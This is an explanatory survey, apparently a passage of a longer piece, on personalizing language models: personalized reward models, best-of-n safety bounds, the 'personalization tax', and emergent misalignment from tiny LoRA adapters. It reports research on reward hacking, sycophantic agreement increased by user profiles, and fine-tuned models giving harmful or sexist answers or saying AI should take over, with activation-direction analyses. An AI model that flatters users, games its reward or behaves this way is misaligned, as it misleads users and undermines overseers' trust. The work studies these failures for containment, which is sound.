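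### What the benchmarks test

Most of these results come from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) describes it as having seven tasks, three of classification and four of writing. Besides the tasks above, the model has to predict how many stars a user gives a product and write a news headline as its author would. LaMP scores tags and categories by how often the model matches the user's choice, ratings by their distance from the true rating, and writing by ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the output shares with what the user wrote.

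None of these scores distinguishes an objectionable preference from any other. If the man's tweets were in the data, a model would get a perfect score for reproducing his contempt word for word and a lower score for softening it. The tests also include no harmful requests, so they can't show whether a user's module weakens the shared limits on what the model will write. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences* does say that a personalized system should keep obeying safety constraints when a user's profile suggests otherwise, but only as a condition for deployment.

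LaMP can't detect spread between topics either. Both OPPU and Profile-to-PEFT list as a limitation that each user in the data does only one task. Somebody who tags films never writes a headline, so nobody can check whether an adapter trained on the tags would change the headlines. LatentPersonal's benchmarks use more varied conversations, but their scores still reward closeness to what the user would want. Sui and colleagues name personalization across tasks as their next step, hoping to find stable preferences that carry over from one task to another. They count carry-over as a success, so they would need a different test to detect a preference that should have stayed within one task.

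## Personalized reward models

Adapters and user embeddings usually change the model that writes the answers. A personalized reward model can leave that model unchanged, since it only scores finished responses. If the provider uses the scores only to pick one of several drafts, the same model writes for the man who despises women as for everyone else, but he sees a different draft. If the provider trains the policy on the scores, his preferences end up in the policy's weights.

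### A shared basis with personal weights

A provider could train a separate reward model for each person, but few people will ever compare thousands of pairs of answers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, took a way round this from recommender systems, which predict what somebody will like from a few of that person's ratings and a great many of other people's. In their design, user u's reward for response y to prompt x is

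r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The vector e(x, y) comes from a frozen, pretrained reward model and has 4,096 entries in the experiments. V is a matrix with 4,096 rows and K columns. Each column turns e(x, y) into a score, so V provides K basis rewards shared by all users. Only w_u is specific to each user. It holds K nonnegative weights that sum to 1 (the set of all such vectors is called a simplex).

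Suppose two basis rewards score response A at (2.0, 0.5) and response B at (1.0, 2.0). For someone with weights (0.8, 0.2), A's reward is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 and B's is 1.2. By the Bradley–Terry rule, a lead of 0.5 means this person prefers A with probability 0.62. For someone with weights (0.2, 0.8), the rewards are 0.8 and 1.8, and the probability of preferring A falls to 0.27. Someone with weights (0.6, 0.4) would be indifferent.

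Because no weight can be negative, a user's reward model cannot favor a response that scores lower than another on every basis reward. If a response C scored (0.5, 0.2), below A on both basis rewards, no user's reward model could favor it over A. Similarly, if every basis reward scored a threat below a refusal, the man's reward model could never favor the threat, whatever his weights. But training picks the columns of V to explain the choices of the people in the data, and nothing ensures that all K columns score threats below refusals.

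LoRe is trained in two stages. The first fits V and the weights of many users together to maximize the probability of the choices those users made. In the second, a new user compares a few pairs of responses, and LoRe fits that person's weights with V frozen. As with a shared bank of adapters, the man's comparisons affect other users' scores only if LoRe used those comparisons in the first stage.

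The same w_u applies to every prompt, so the formula does not confine a preference to the topic where it was learned. If the man's choices on political questions raise the weight of a basis reward that favors contemptuous text, the higher weight also affects how the model scores recipes.

### Latents, prototypes and features

LoRe's weights are simple multipliers. An earlier method, variational preference learning or VPL, allows the user's influence on the reward to take almost any form. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that takes a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over a latent z, a vector that stands for whatever the comparisons reveal about the person. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximizes

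E[ log P(the user's choice | z) ] − D( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

where the average E is over values of z drawn from q. The first term is higher when the model predicts the user's choices well. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it penalizes q for straying from a fixed distribution p. A new user needs no training, since the encoder can produce a z for anyone who has compared a few answers.

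PAL, another method from 2024, gives each user an "ideal point" in a space of responses and scores a response by its distance from that point. Bose and colleagues describe the ideal point as a weighted average of a fixed set of prototypes, with the weights again on a simplex. In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and they show that this version is a special case of their own formula.

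Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, object that PAL can't represent a user whose ideal point lies outside the region that the prototypes span. Their own design, from Google DeepMind, has the same structure as LoRe but lets weights take either sign:

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_u

The network φ outputs a list of reward features, which it learns from comparisons labeled with the rater who made them. According to Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed the same architecture at about the same time under the name reward factorization. Shenfeld and colleagues' version adds a more stable way to start training and a method for choosing which comparisons to ask a new user about.

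Once the features are frozen, fitting a new user is logistic regression, which needs little data. Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each new user, the model correctly predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices, compared with 62.6% for a reward model shared by all users. Fitting personal weights to the shared model's features barely helped, which suggests that training has to distinguish between raters from the start.

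They also derive a bound on how far the error on new users can exceed the training error. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly sampled rater. A provider that collected data this way would get very few comparisons from each of many people, which would also keep any one person's influence on the shared features small.

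### Whether the personal weights predict anything

Experimenters choose the preferences of invented users. To study real users, researchers often use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their own conversations with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted the choices of new PRISM users 71.0% of the time, ten percentage points better than a common reward model.

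That result has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in LoRe's released code. It stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. Fixing the bug cut accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the frozen reward model LoRe starts from. They corresponded with Bose and colleagues and attribute the published figures to the same bug.

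Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also reran LoRe on PRISM and got 63.0%, against 64.4% for a common reward model. Their own method, meta reward modeling, keeps the weighted sum of basis rewards but learns a good starting point for the weights, w₀. A new user's weights are one or a few small steps away:

w_u = w₀ − α ∇L_u(w₀)

L_u is the prediction error on the user's few comparisons, ∇L_u is its gradient, and α sets the length of the step. During training, the system takes such a step for one user after another, checks how well the result predicts that user's other choices, and adjusts w₀ and the basis rewards to improve those predictions. Users whose choices the model predicts badly get more weight.

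Meta reward modeling reached 65.3% accuracy on PRISM, less than a point above the common model. Some of this gain comes from a newer underlying frozen model, since it scored 64.9% with the older one that most of the competing methods used. For the tenth of users it predicted worst, accuracy was 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those users probably scored low by chance. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 43%.

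Reward basis decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, is a more direct test of whether the personal part matters. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The population term w̄ is shared by all users, and δ_u is each user's departure from it. Setting every δ_u to zero after training changed accuracy on Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, by 0.07 percentage points, which is well within the noise. The model still beat the frozen reward model by three points, but all of that gain came from the population term. Personal terms were no more useful for users with more than 250 comparisons. For new users, a personal term fitted to five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than the population term alone, and fitting it to more comparisons only closed that gap.

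The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. On invented users with conflicting tastes, a user's own reward direction predicted 91% of choices, while a shared direction predicted 52%. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's own data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. They concede that real preferences may be weaker, or may take a form that a weighted sum can't capture. They also used a single frozen model throughout, and if its vectors omit something a user cares about, no choice of weights can recover it.

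If personal weights hold almost nothing about a person, they hold no objectionable values either, but then the assistant hasn't been fitted to anyone. Whatever the model learned from the comparisons went into the shared part, where the provider least wants the man's contempt. He may also be easier to fit than the typical PRISM participant, because someone who always picks the contemptuous answer produces a strong and consistent signal, much like the ones that Eldagla and colleagues planted.

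*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a reward model can identify which of two good answers suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, each paired with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for factual accuracy and helpfulness, though those that avoided the list scored a little lower. For meeting the user's wishes, responses that met the list averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and those that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

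The highest accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. The model saw nothing about the user, so this figure mostly measures how often a user's preference matches what people in general want. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often improved, when another model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes.

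Methods built for personalization did no better. VPL scored between 58% and 67% depending on the subject, and PAL was close to chance. However, the benchmark is a weak test of methods that expect several comparisons from each person, because it has only one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to fit.

### Choosing among answers without changing the policy

With best-of-n, the reward model can only choose among responses that the unchanged policy has written. This puts a limit on how much harm even a very bad reward model can do. Take any kind of response, such as one that contains a threat, and let p be the probability that the policy writes one in a single draw. The user can see a threat only if at least one of the n drafts contains it, so

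P(the user sees a threat) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If p is 0.0001 and n is 16, the limit is 0.0016, or about one in 625. That is the worst case, in which the man's reward model ranks threats above everything else. The bound doesn't depend on how the reward model works or what data it learned from.

A second bound limits the change in the distribution of answers as a whole. Rank the policy's possible responses by reward, and let u be the share that score below a given response. Choosing the best of n drafts multiplies the probability of that response by about n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is never more than n. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives the divergence from the base policy:

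D ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. At n = 40 it is still only 2.71.

Barreto and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 40 responses from two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They fitted each invented user's weights to 30 comparisons. Responses selected with the personalized model beat those selected with a common reward model, and the advantage grew with n. They argue that the language model itself acts as a safeguard, because if it writes accurate and ethical text, re-ranking mostly affects subjective matters such as prose style.

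By the strict definition of containment of safety, best-of-n can still fail, because it can make a threat up to 16 times as likely. Over 1,000 requests with p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one threat is about 10% without the reward model and could reach 80% with it. The bound doesn't help with things the policy writes fairly often. If 5% of its answers to some question contain a sneer, the man could see one up to 56% of the time. And p depends on the prompt, so a jailbreak that makes the policy more likely to write threats weakens the safeguard before the reward model scores anything.

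Best-of-n is better at containing a user's values by topic. If the policy almost never puts contempt for women into a recipe, the man's reward model will almost never have such a recipe to choose. Removing his reward model also restores the original behavior exactly, since nothing else has changed. The main drawback is that the provider has to generate n answers for every one it shows.

### Training the policy on a personal reward

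A provider can avoid that cost by training the policy to write what the user's reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀, with a strength β. The policy that makes the best trade-off is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r_u(x, y)/β)

Training a policy on the reward model with a KL penalty has no equivalent of the limit n in best-of-n sampling. Suppose that a threat has probability 0.0001 under the base policy, that its reward is 10 points higher than any other response's, and that β is 1. The factor e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the optimal policy would write the threat 69% of the time. With best-of-16, the same reward model could raise the threat's probability to at most 0.16%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and a larger β reduces the effect, but the result still depends on the size of the rewards.

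Comparisons give little information about the size of a reward. Poddar and colleagues point out that the learned rewards can differ greatly in scale between users, and they add a step to keep them within bounds. They then train one policy for all users, which takes the latent z as an input and learns to maximize the reward for many values of z. The policy's weights therefore reflect the whole range of preferences in the training data, and deleting one user's z does not change those weights.

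Bose and colleagues suggest combining LoRe with existing methods that train one policy per basis reward and mix them according to the user's weights. The man would then contribute only K numbers. But each of those policies has already moved away from the base, so mixing them doesn't restore the best-of-n bound. Training also changes how a policy answers prompts that the reward model never scored, so containment by topic depends on how fine-tuning generalizes, as it does with adapters.

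### The personalization tax

Fitting a reward model to a user may also make it worse at judging safety. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call such losses the "personalization tax" in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They started with a reward model that was already good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones and sound reasoning from unsound, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's comparisons. For contrast, they fine-tuned one model on all users' comparisons pooled.

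The experiments used three datasets. TL;DR has summaries of Reddit posts, and the experiments included only the five annotators who had judged the most pairs of summaries. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences for expertise, level of detail and style, so they disagree about nearly every pair. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting users' choices and its accuracy on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, an older benchmark of general quality.

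| Data for fine-tuning | Reward model | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 51–65% | 92% | 84% |
| TL;DR | One per user | 65% | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM | One per user | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM | Pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | One per user | 66% | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% |

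On P-SOUPS, the personal models lost ten points in safety and seven in reasoning. On Personal-LLM, they lost four points in safety and one in reasoning. On TL;DR they lost nothing, but the original model already predicted those users' choices 65% of the time, and fine-tuning did not improve on that. The TL;DR result is therefore little evidence about whether a provider can personalize a reward model without these losses.

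The P-SOUPS result matters more for containment because its users want nothing objectionable. They differ on whether an answer should suit a beginner or an expert, how detailed it should be, and what style it should use. Fitting a reward model to these preferences still made it noticeably worse at recognizing unsafe responses.

Dong and colleagues report that personalization can reduce safety and reasoning by up to 20%, but personalization is probably not the cause. The pooled model did worse than the personal ones on both measures on every dataset, and on P-SOUPS it lost 22 points in safety while learning nothing useful about the users. A more likely cause is fine-tuning on comparisons that don't involve safety, which does more damage when the comparisons contradict one another. Separate models avoid these contradictions and also work better for unusual users. On Personal-LLM, one simulated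 user disagreed with the majority about two thirds of the time. The pooled model predicted that user's choices only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for the user's own model.

The effect of the tax depends on how the provider uses the scores. Under best-of-n, the bound still applies even if the reward model fails to detect a threat. If the provider trains a policy on the reward model, the policy learns to maximize scores that include the model's mistakes about safety. Dong and colleagues did not test designs like LoRe, which leave the underlying reward model frozen and may lose less.

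### Reward hacking and flattery

A reward model only approximates what the user wants, so a policy trained on it may learn to write responses that score well for the wrong reasons, which is called reward hacking. The bug in LoRe's code shows how this could begin. A reward model reached 98% accuracy on held-out comparisons by recognizing punctuation, and a policy trained on its scores would have learned to avoid stray brackets. The held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. Personal reward models may be especially easy to exploit, since a few dozen comparisons leave much about the user unknown.

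Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it guides a policy. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the answers a small policy gave when guided by each one. The rank correlation was 0.26 under best-of-16 and 0.37 under reinforcement learning. They call the benchmark a faithful predictor, and it did predict better than two older benchmarks, but with six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

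Flattery is a more specific worry. If the man likes answers that agree with him, a reward model fitted to his choices will score agreement highly, and no other users' choices will dilute the effect. Barreto and colleagues list sycophancy and echo chambers among the risks of their own method.

None of these studies measured flattery in a personalized reward model, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested several related mechanisms at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. In three datasets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable response over the less agreeable one by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right, so ordinary preference data seem to push models towards flattery only weakly.

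Training a model on a judge's scores can strengthen the push toward inappropriate agreement. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge whose instructions emphasized a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, then did a matching run that emphasized the opposite. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge's instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The gap grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to about 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce the effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results.

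The largest effect came without training, from placing a short profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. This weakens the protection that best-of-n offers. If the provider puts the man's profile in the prompt and also ranks the drafts by his reward model, the profile makes a flattering draft more likely, and the ranking can then multiply that probability by as much as n.

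## What rank-1 adapters have been shown to do

The argument from small modules assumes that a very small adapter can learn only what its training data teaches. Rank 1 is the strictest test of that assumption because it is the lowest rank LoRA allows. In 2025, researchers trained rank-1 adapters on narrow sets of bad advice, and the models began to misbehave on unrelated questions.

### A condition and a response

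At rank 1, A and B are each just a vector. Call them a and b. Suppose a developer attaches the adapter to a down-projection. The output of that matrix goes into the residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. If x is the input to the down-projection and h is the residual stream just after the layer, the adapter changes h to

h′ = h + s (a · x) b

Here s is LoRA's scaling factor. Soligo and Turner (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, describe the two vectors as an "if" and a "then". The vector a is the "if", because a · x is large when the input resembles a and close to zero when it doesn't. The vector b is the "then", because the adapter always adds this direction, in an amount that varies from token to token.

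Training on bad medical advice could, for example, produce a vector a for which a · x is about 3 on questions about fevers and 0.05 on questions about roast chicken. The adapter would then push towards bad advice sixty times as hard on fevers as on chicken, which is close to ideal containment by topic. But training could also produce an a for which a · x is about 3 on everything. Both adapters might fit the medical examples equally well, since none of those examples is about chicken. Nothing in the formula favors the selective adapter, and training tends to favor the indiscriminate one.

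### One adapter is enough

Soligo and Turner fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on health questions paired with harmful answers. In one version, they used nine rank-1 adapters on the down-projections of nine of the model's 48 layers, with about 170,000 trainable parameters in total, or one for every 87,000 in the model. They then asked the model the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' experiments, none of which mentions medicine, and 11.25% of its answers were misaligned.

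They also trained a larger version with rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in every layer, 336 adapters in total. It had roughly 800 times as many trainable parameters, and 18.8% of its answers were misaligned, less than double the smaller version's rate.

A single rank-1 adapter in one layer also makes this model broadly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* reports an independent rerun on the same model, using risky financial advice instead of medical advice, in which both a single rank-1 adapter and a full set of rank-32 adapters reproduced the effect. The rank-1 adapter used a scaling constant α of 256, and the rank-32 adapters used 64. Under LoRA's original rule, s = α/r, those settings multiply BA by 256 and by 2. A developer can therefore compensate for having only one direction by using a much larger multiplier.

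Kaczér, Karimi and colleagues found the same effect outside Qwen. In their research poster, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, rank 1 was enough on OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after training on insecure code. An adapter's output may not even need to depend on its input. In *One shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained a fixed vector on one harmful example, and adding it to a model's activations made harmful answers to unrelated questions more common.

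These results are evidence against containment by topic, but not against removability, since the shared weights stayed frozen. They also don't show that the model stops refusing harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* tested this with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of such requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. It concluded that emergent misalignment mostly means harmful answers to harmless questions. The assistant might give harmful advice about a marriage and still refuse to write a threat.

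Their rerun also shows how sensitive the effect is to trivial features of the data. After misaligning a model, the researchers trained it on safe financial advice. About 40 examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. This apparent immunity depended on the safe answers being much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice misaligned the model again. Anyone who trains an adapter on one person's writing has little control over such features. For instance, a user's angry posts may well be shorter than their calm ones.

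### Misalignment directions

The activations inside a misaligned model offer a clue to how so small an adapter can do so much. Soligo and Turner collected aligned and misaligned answers and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each kind. The difference between the averages is a misalignment direction:

d = mean of h over misaligned answers − mean of h over aligned answers

They calculated one for each of the 48 layers. Adding d to the ordinary chat model, which had no adapter, also made it misaligned. This worked at single layers from the 12th to the 31st, and adding d at the middle layers made up to 50% of the answers misaligned.

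Removing the direction had the opposite effect. If d̂ is d scaled to length 1, the operation is

h → h − (h · d̂) d̂

which deletes whatever part of h lies along d and leaves the rest alone. With each layer's own direction removed, the nine-adapter model's misalignment rate fell from 11.25% to zero. Removing just the direction from layer 24, but at every layer, cut it to 1%. Soligo and Turner then applied that same direction to a different model, which had 336 rank-32 adapters trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. Its misalignment rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

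So adapters that differ greatly in size and training data can produce misalignment partly through the same mechanism. Soligo and Turner infer that the relevant directions already exist in the chat model before fine-tuning. If they are right, an adapter's capacity is a poor predictor of what it can bring out in the model.

The b of a misaligning rank-1 adapter hardly points along d. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was only 0.04. Two random vectors with 5,120 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.014, so 0.04 is not much above chance. About 0.16% of b's squared length (0.04 squared) lies along d.

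When Soligo and Turner removed the small component of b along d from a single adapter at layer 24, misalignment fell by 30%. Removing d from the residual stream at the same layer cut misalignment by 76%, and removing it at every layer cut it by 98%. They suggest that b contains a little of the relevant direction among a lot of noise. They also suspect that b and d, though different where the adapter acts, cause similar changes in later layers. Those changes had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above what random vectors gave.

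This makes it harder for a provider to inspect personal adapters before loading them. Comparing the b of a user's adapter with a known misalignment direction at the same layer could show almost no resemblance, even if the adapter makes the whole model misaligned.

Soligo and Turner also looked for directions behind particular kinds of misbehavior. Their medical model often produced sexist answers, suggested illegal ways to make money, or said that AI should take over. They calculated a direction from only the answers that dealt with gender. When they added it to a model, every misaligned answer was sexist. They did the same for medicine and finance. All three directions overlapped heavily with the general one (cosines between 0.65 and 0.95).

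This evidence doesn't show that a model can't learn contempt for women without learning malice in general. The sexist answers came from a model that was already broadly misaligned, so a direction calculated from them would contain general misalignment in any case. Soligo and Turner warn against thinking that they have found a "sexism" vector.

A high cosine can also overstate how similar two directions are, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated vectors may both lie partly along those directions. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They calculated misalignment directions from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The correction lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected cosine was 0.27, between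 code and medicine, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Code directions calculated from separate training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, so noise does not explain the low cosines between datasets.

On this evidence, there are several slightly overlapping misalignment directions, rather than one that every dataset activates. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on a model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction from a band of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, and removing it from all layers cut misalignment to 3.1%, with some loss of coherence. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model did not eliminate the misalignment.

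This result is compatible with Soligo and Turner's finding of transfer from medicine to sports, because the two teams tested different pairs of datasets. Sports advice may have more in common with medical advice than code does. But the result makes it less likely that deleting one direction would make every user's adapter safe.

### What the nine adapters learned

Each rank-1 adapter produces only one number per token, which makes it unusually easy to study. Soligo and Turner used those numbers to look for conditional behavior in the nine-adapter model. They sorted its answers into four groups by whether they were about medicine and whether they were misaligned, then trained simple classifiers to tell one group from another using only the nine numbers.

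Every classifier was right more than 60% of the time, and the best, which separated good medical answers from bad ones, reached 69%. If the two groups are equally common, guessing gives 50%. The adapters therefore respond to both topic and misalignment, but don't distinguish either very accurately.

The classifiers also suggested a division of labor. Two adapters, in layers 21 and 23, distinguished misaligned answers about medicine from other misaligned answers. Six adapters distinguished misaligned from aligned answers on other subjects. One adapter had no clear role. Soligo and Turner tested this by steering the model with some of the adapters at a time:

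| Adapters used | Misaligned answers | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Six general adapters | 52% | No harmful answer was about medicine |
| Two medical adapters | 75% | 7.7% of answers were misaligned and medical |
| Two medical adapters, with the six general ones reversed | 13% | 30% of answers discussed medicine |

Without steering, about 1% of answers were medical. Soligo and Turner call these results strong evidence that the adapters specialize, and the differences in medical content support this. But the specialization is far from clean. The two "medical" adapters produced more misalignment than the six general ones, and most of it had nothing to do with medicine. The researchers had to steer against the general adapters to get anything like narrow misbehavior, and even then 13% of the answers were misaligned.

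The topic itself also came up in unrelated answers. In the last of these tests, nearly a third of the answers mentioned medicine, although none of the questions did. The equivalent in a personal assistant would be bringing up a man's views about women when he asked about something else, even if the rest of the answer was harmless.

This experiment suggests that training may divide the work usefully among several adapters without producing one that the provider can safely keep or discard on its own. The provider therefore may not be able to remove the user's contempt by deleting a single adapter. If there were only one adapter, the provider would have no separate parts to keep or discard.

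### Whether a smaller adapter is safer

Limiting an adapter to rank 1 may not prevent emergent misalignment, but it may still be safer than using rank 64. Several researchers have compared ranks, and their results conflict.

Drake and Eberstadt found the steepest trend, in the opposite direction from what one might expect. They trained Qwen2.5-32B for one pass through Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure coding examples, and trained matching models on secure code. They used both the pretrained base model and the instruction-tuned version, with the same plain-text format for each, and trained on the answers but not the requests. They then collected at least 800 answers from each model to the eight open-ended questions.

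Their main comparison was between rank-32 adapters on all linear layers and full fine-tuning. For the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.1%. The contrast held up over four matched training runs. They then varied the rank:

| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers |
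|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The smallest adapter was the worst, by a factor of eight. Drake and Eberstadt think that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training draws on a misaligned persona that the model already has. Consistent with this, the cosine between the change in activations from fine-tuning and the misalignment direction was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the activations moved slightly away from the misalignment direction.

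Models fine-tuned on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which would lower the misalignment rate without making the model better behaved. The right-hand column of the table therefore gives the rate among prose answers only. That rate also falls, so code answers can't be the whole explanation.

The bigger weakness is that each rank had only one training run. At rank 32, the rate was 5.1% here and 3.4% in the main comparison, which shows how much that could matter. The interval for how far the insecure-code model's rate exceeded the secure-code model's there was 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. The differences between neighboring ranks could easily be noise, but the drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is harder to dismiss.

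The result also depends on the size of the model. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Yet Soligo and Turner got 11.25% misalignment with nine rank-1 adapters in the same 14-billion-parameter family. The obvious difference is that Soligo and Turner used medical advice data rather than code.

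Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, kept the model (Qwen2.5-7B) and the rank (32) fixed, which allows a cleaner comparison of datasets. Training on insecure code made 4.0% of answers misaligned, compared with 19.8% for bad medical advice, 25.3% for bad legal advice and 26.3% for bad security advice. These are single runs too, but the gaps are large. Their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was ten times Drake and Eberstadt's. That may be why code had a somewhat stronger effect here than in Drake and Eberstadt's 7-billion-parameter models.

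Full fine-tuning is not a safe alternative either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The rate was 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after extreme sports advice. The sports answers were the most openly harmful of the three in a separate rating, but training on them produced the least misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did not train adapters on the medical data, so it is unknown whether a higher rank would have helped there.

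Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested a similar idea at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI but predicted a different curve, with misalignment highest at intermediate ranks. Cundy expected very small adapters to learn too little to cause misalignment and very large ones to learn the coding task itself. Cundy trained adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. On average, misalignment did peak near rank 50.

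The peak was only about 2%, however, and most of it came from two of the eight questions, one about the model's wishes and one about making money quickly. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which Cundy's hypothesis doesn't explain. For ranks above 192, Cundy compressed the weights to four bits to fit them into memory, so those runs differ from the rest in more than rank. Cundy calls the results quite noisy and acknowledges that they may reflect a quirk of a few questions.

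*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) used the same Coder model but trained adapters on one layer at a time. Adapters on layers 21 and 41 had a large effect, those on layer 31 a moderate one, and those on layer 51 almost none. Rank 32 generally had a stronger effect than rank 4. An adapter's layer may therefore matter as much as its rank.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that misalignment rose steadily with rank. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. A judge scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they kept the highest score. The average of these scores rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256.

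A score of 71 does not mean that 71% of answers were misaligned, and keeping the worst of three scores makes the model look worse than a typical answer would. Gulati and Raval say that averaging the three scores gives the same upward trend. They report 39.12 ± 1.51 for rank 8 and exactly the same score and margin for a rank-128 adapter trained on data that were only 10% harmful, so one of the two may be a copying error.

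Their text-only test is more encouraging for containment. On questions without a picture, the model scored only 1.2 at rank 8, compared with 41 at rank 128. In this case, the smaller adapter mostly confined the racism learned from photographs to questions that came with an image.

| Study | Model and training data | Ranks | Measure | Result as rank rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code | 1–64 | Share of all answers | Falls from 10.4% to 1.3% |
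| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, insecure code | 1–64 | Share of all answers | Flat, at about 2% or less |
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | 2–512 | Share of answers | Noisy peak of about 2% near rank 50 |
| *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code, one layer | 4 and 32 | Plotted judge scores | Generally stronger at rank 32 |
| Gulati and Raval | Gemma3-4B, racist answers about faces | 8–256 | Worst of three scores, 0–100 | Rises from 39 to 71 |

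These experiments differ in model, data, learning rate and measure as well as rank. Even within one experiment, raising the rank can change other things. Gulati and Raval set α equal to the rank, which keeps the multiplier s at 1. A rank-256 adapter then adds up 32 times as many terms as a rank-8 one, so it may simply have moved the model further in the same number of steps.

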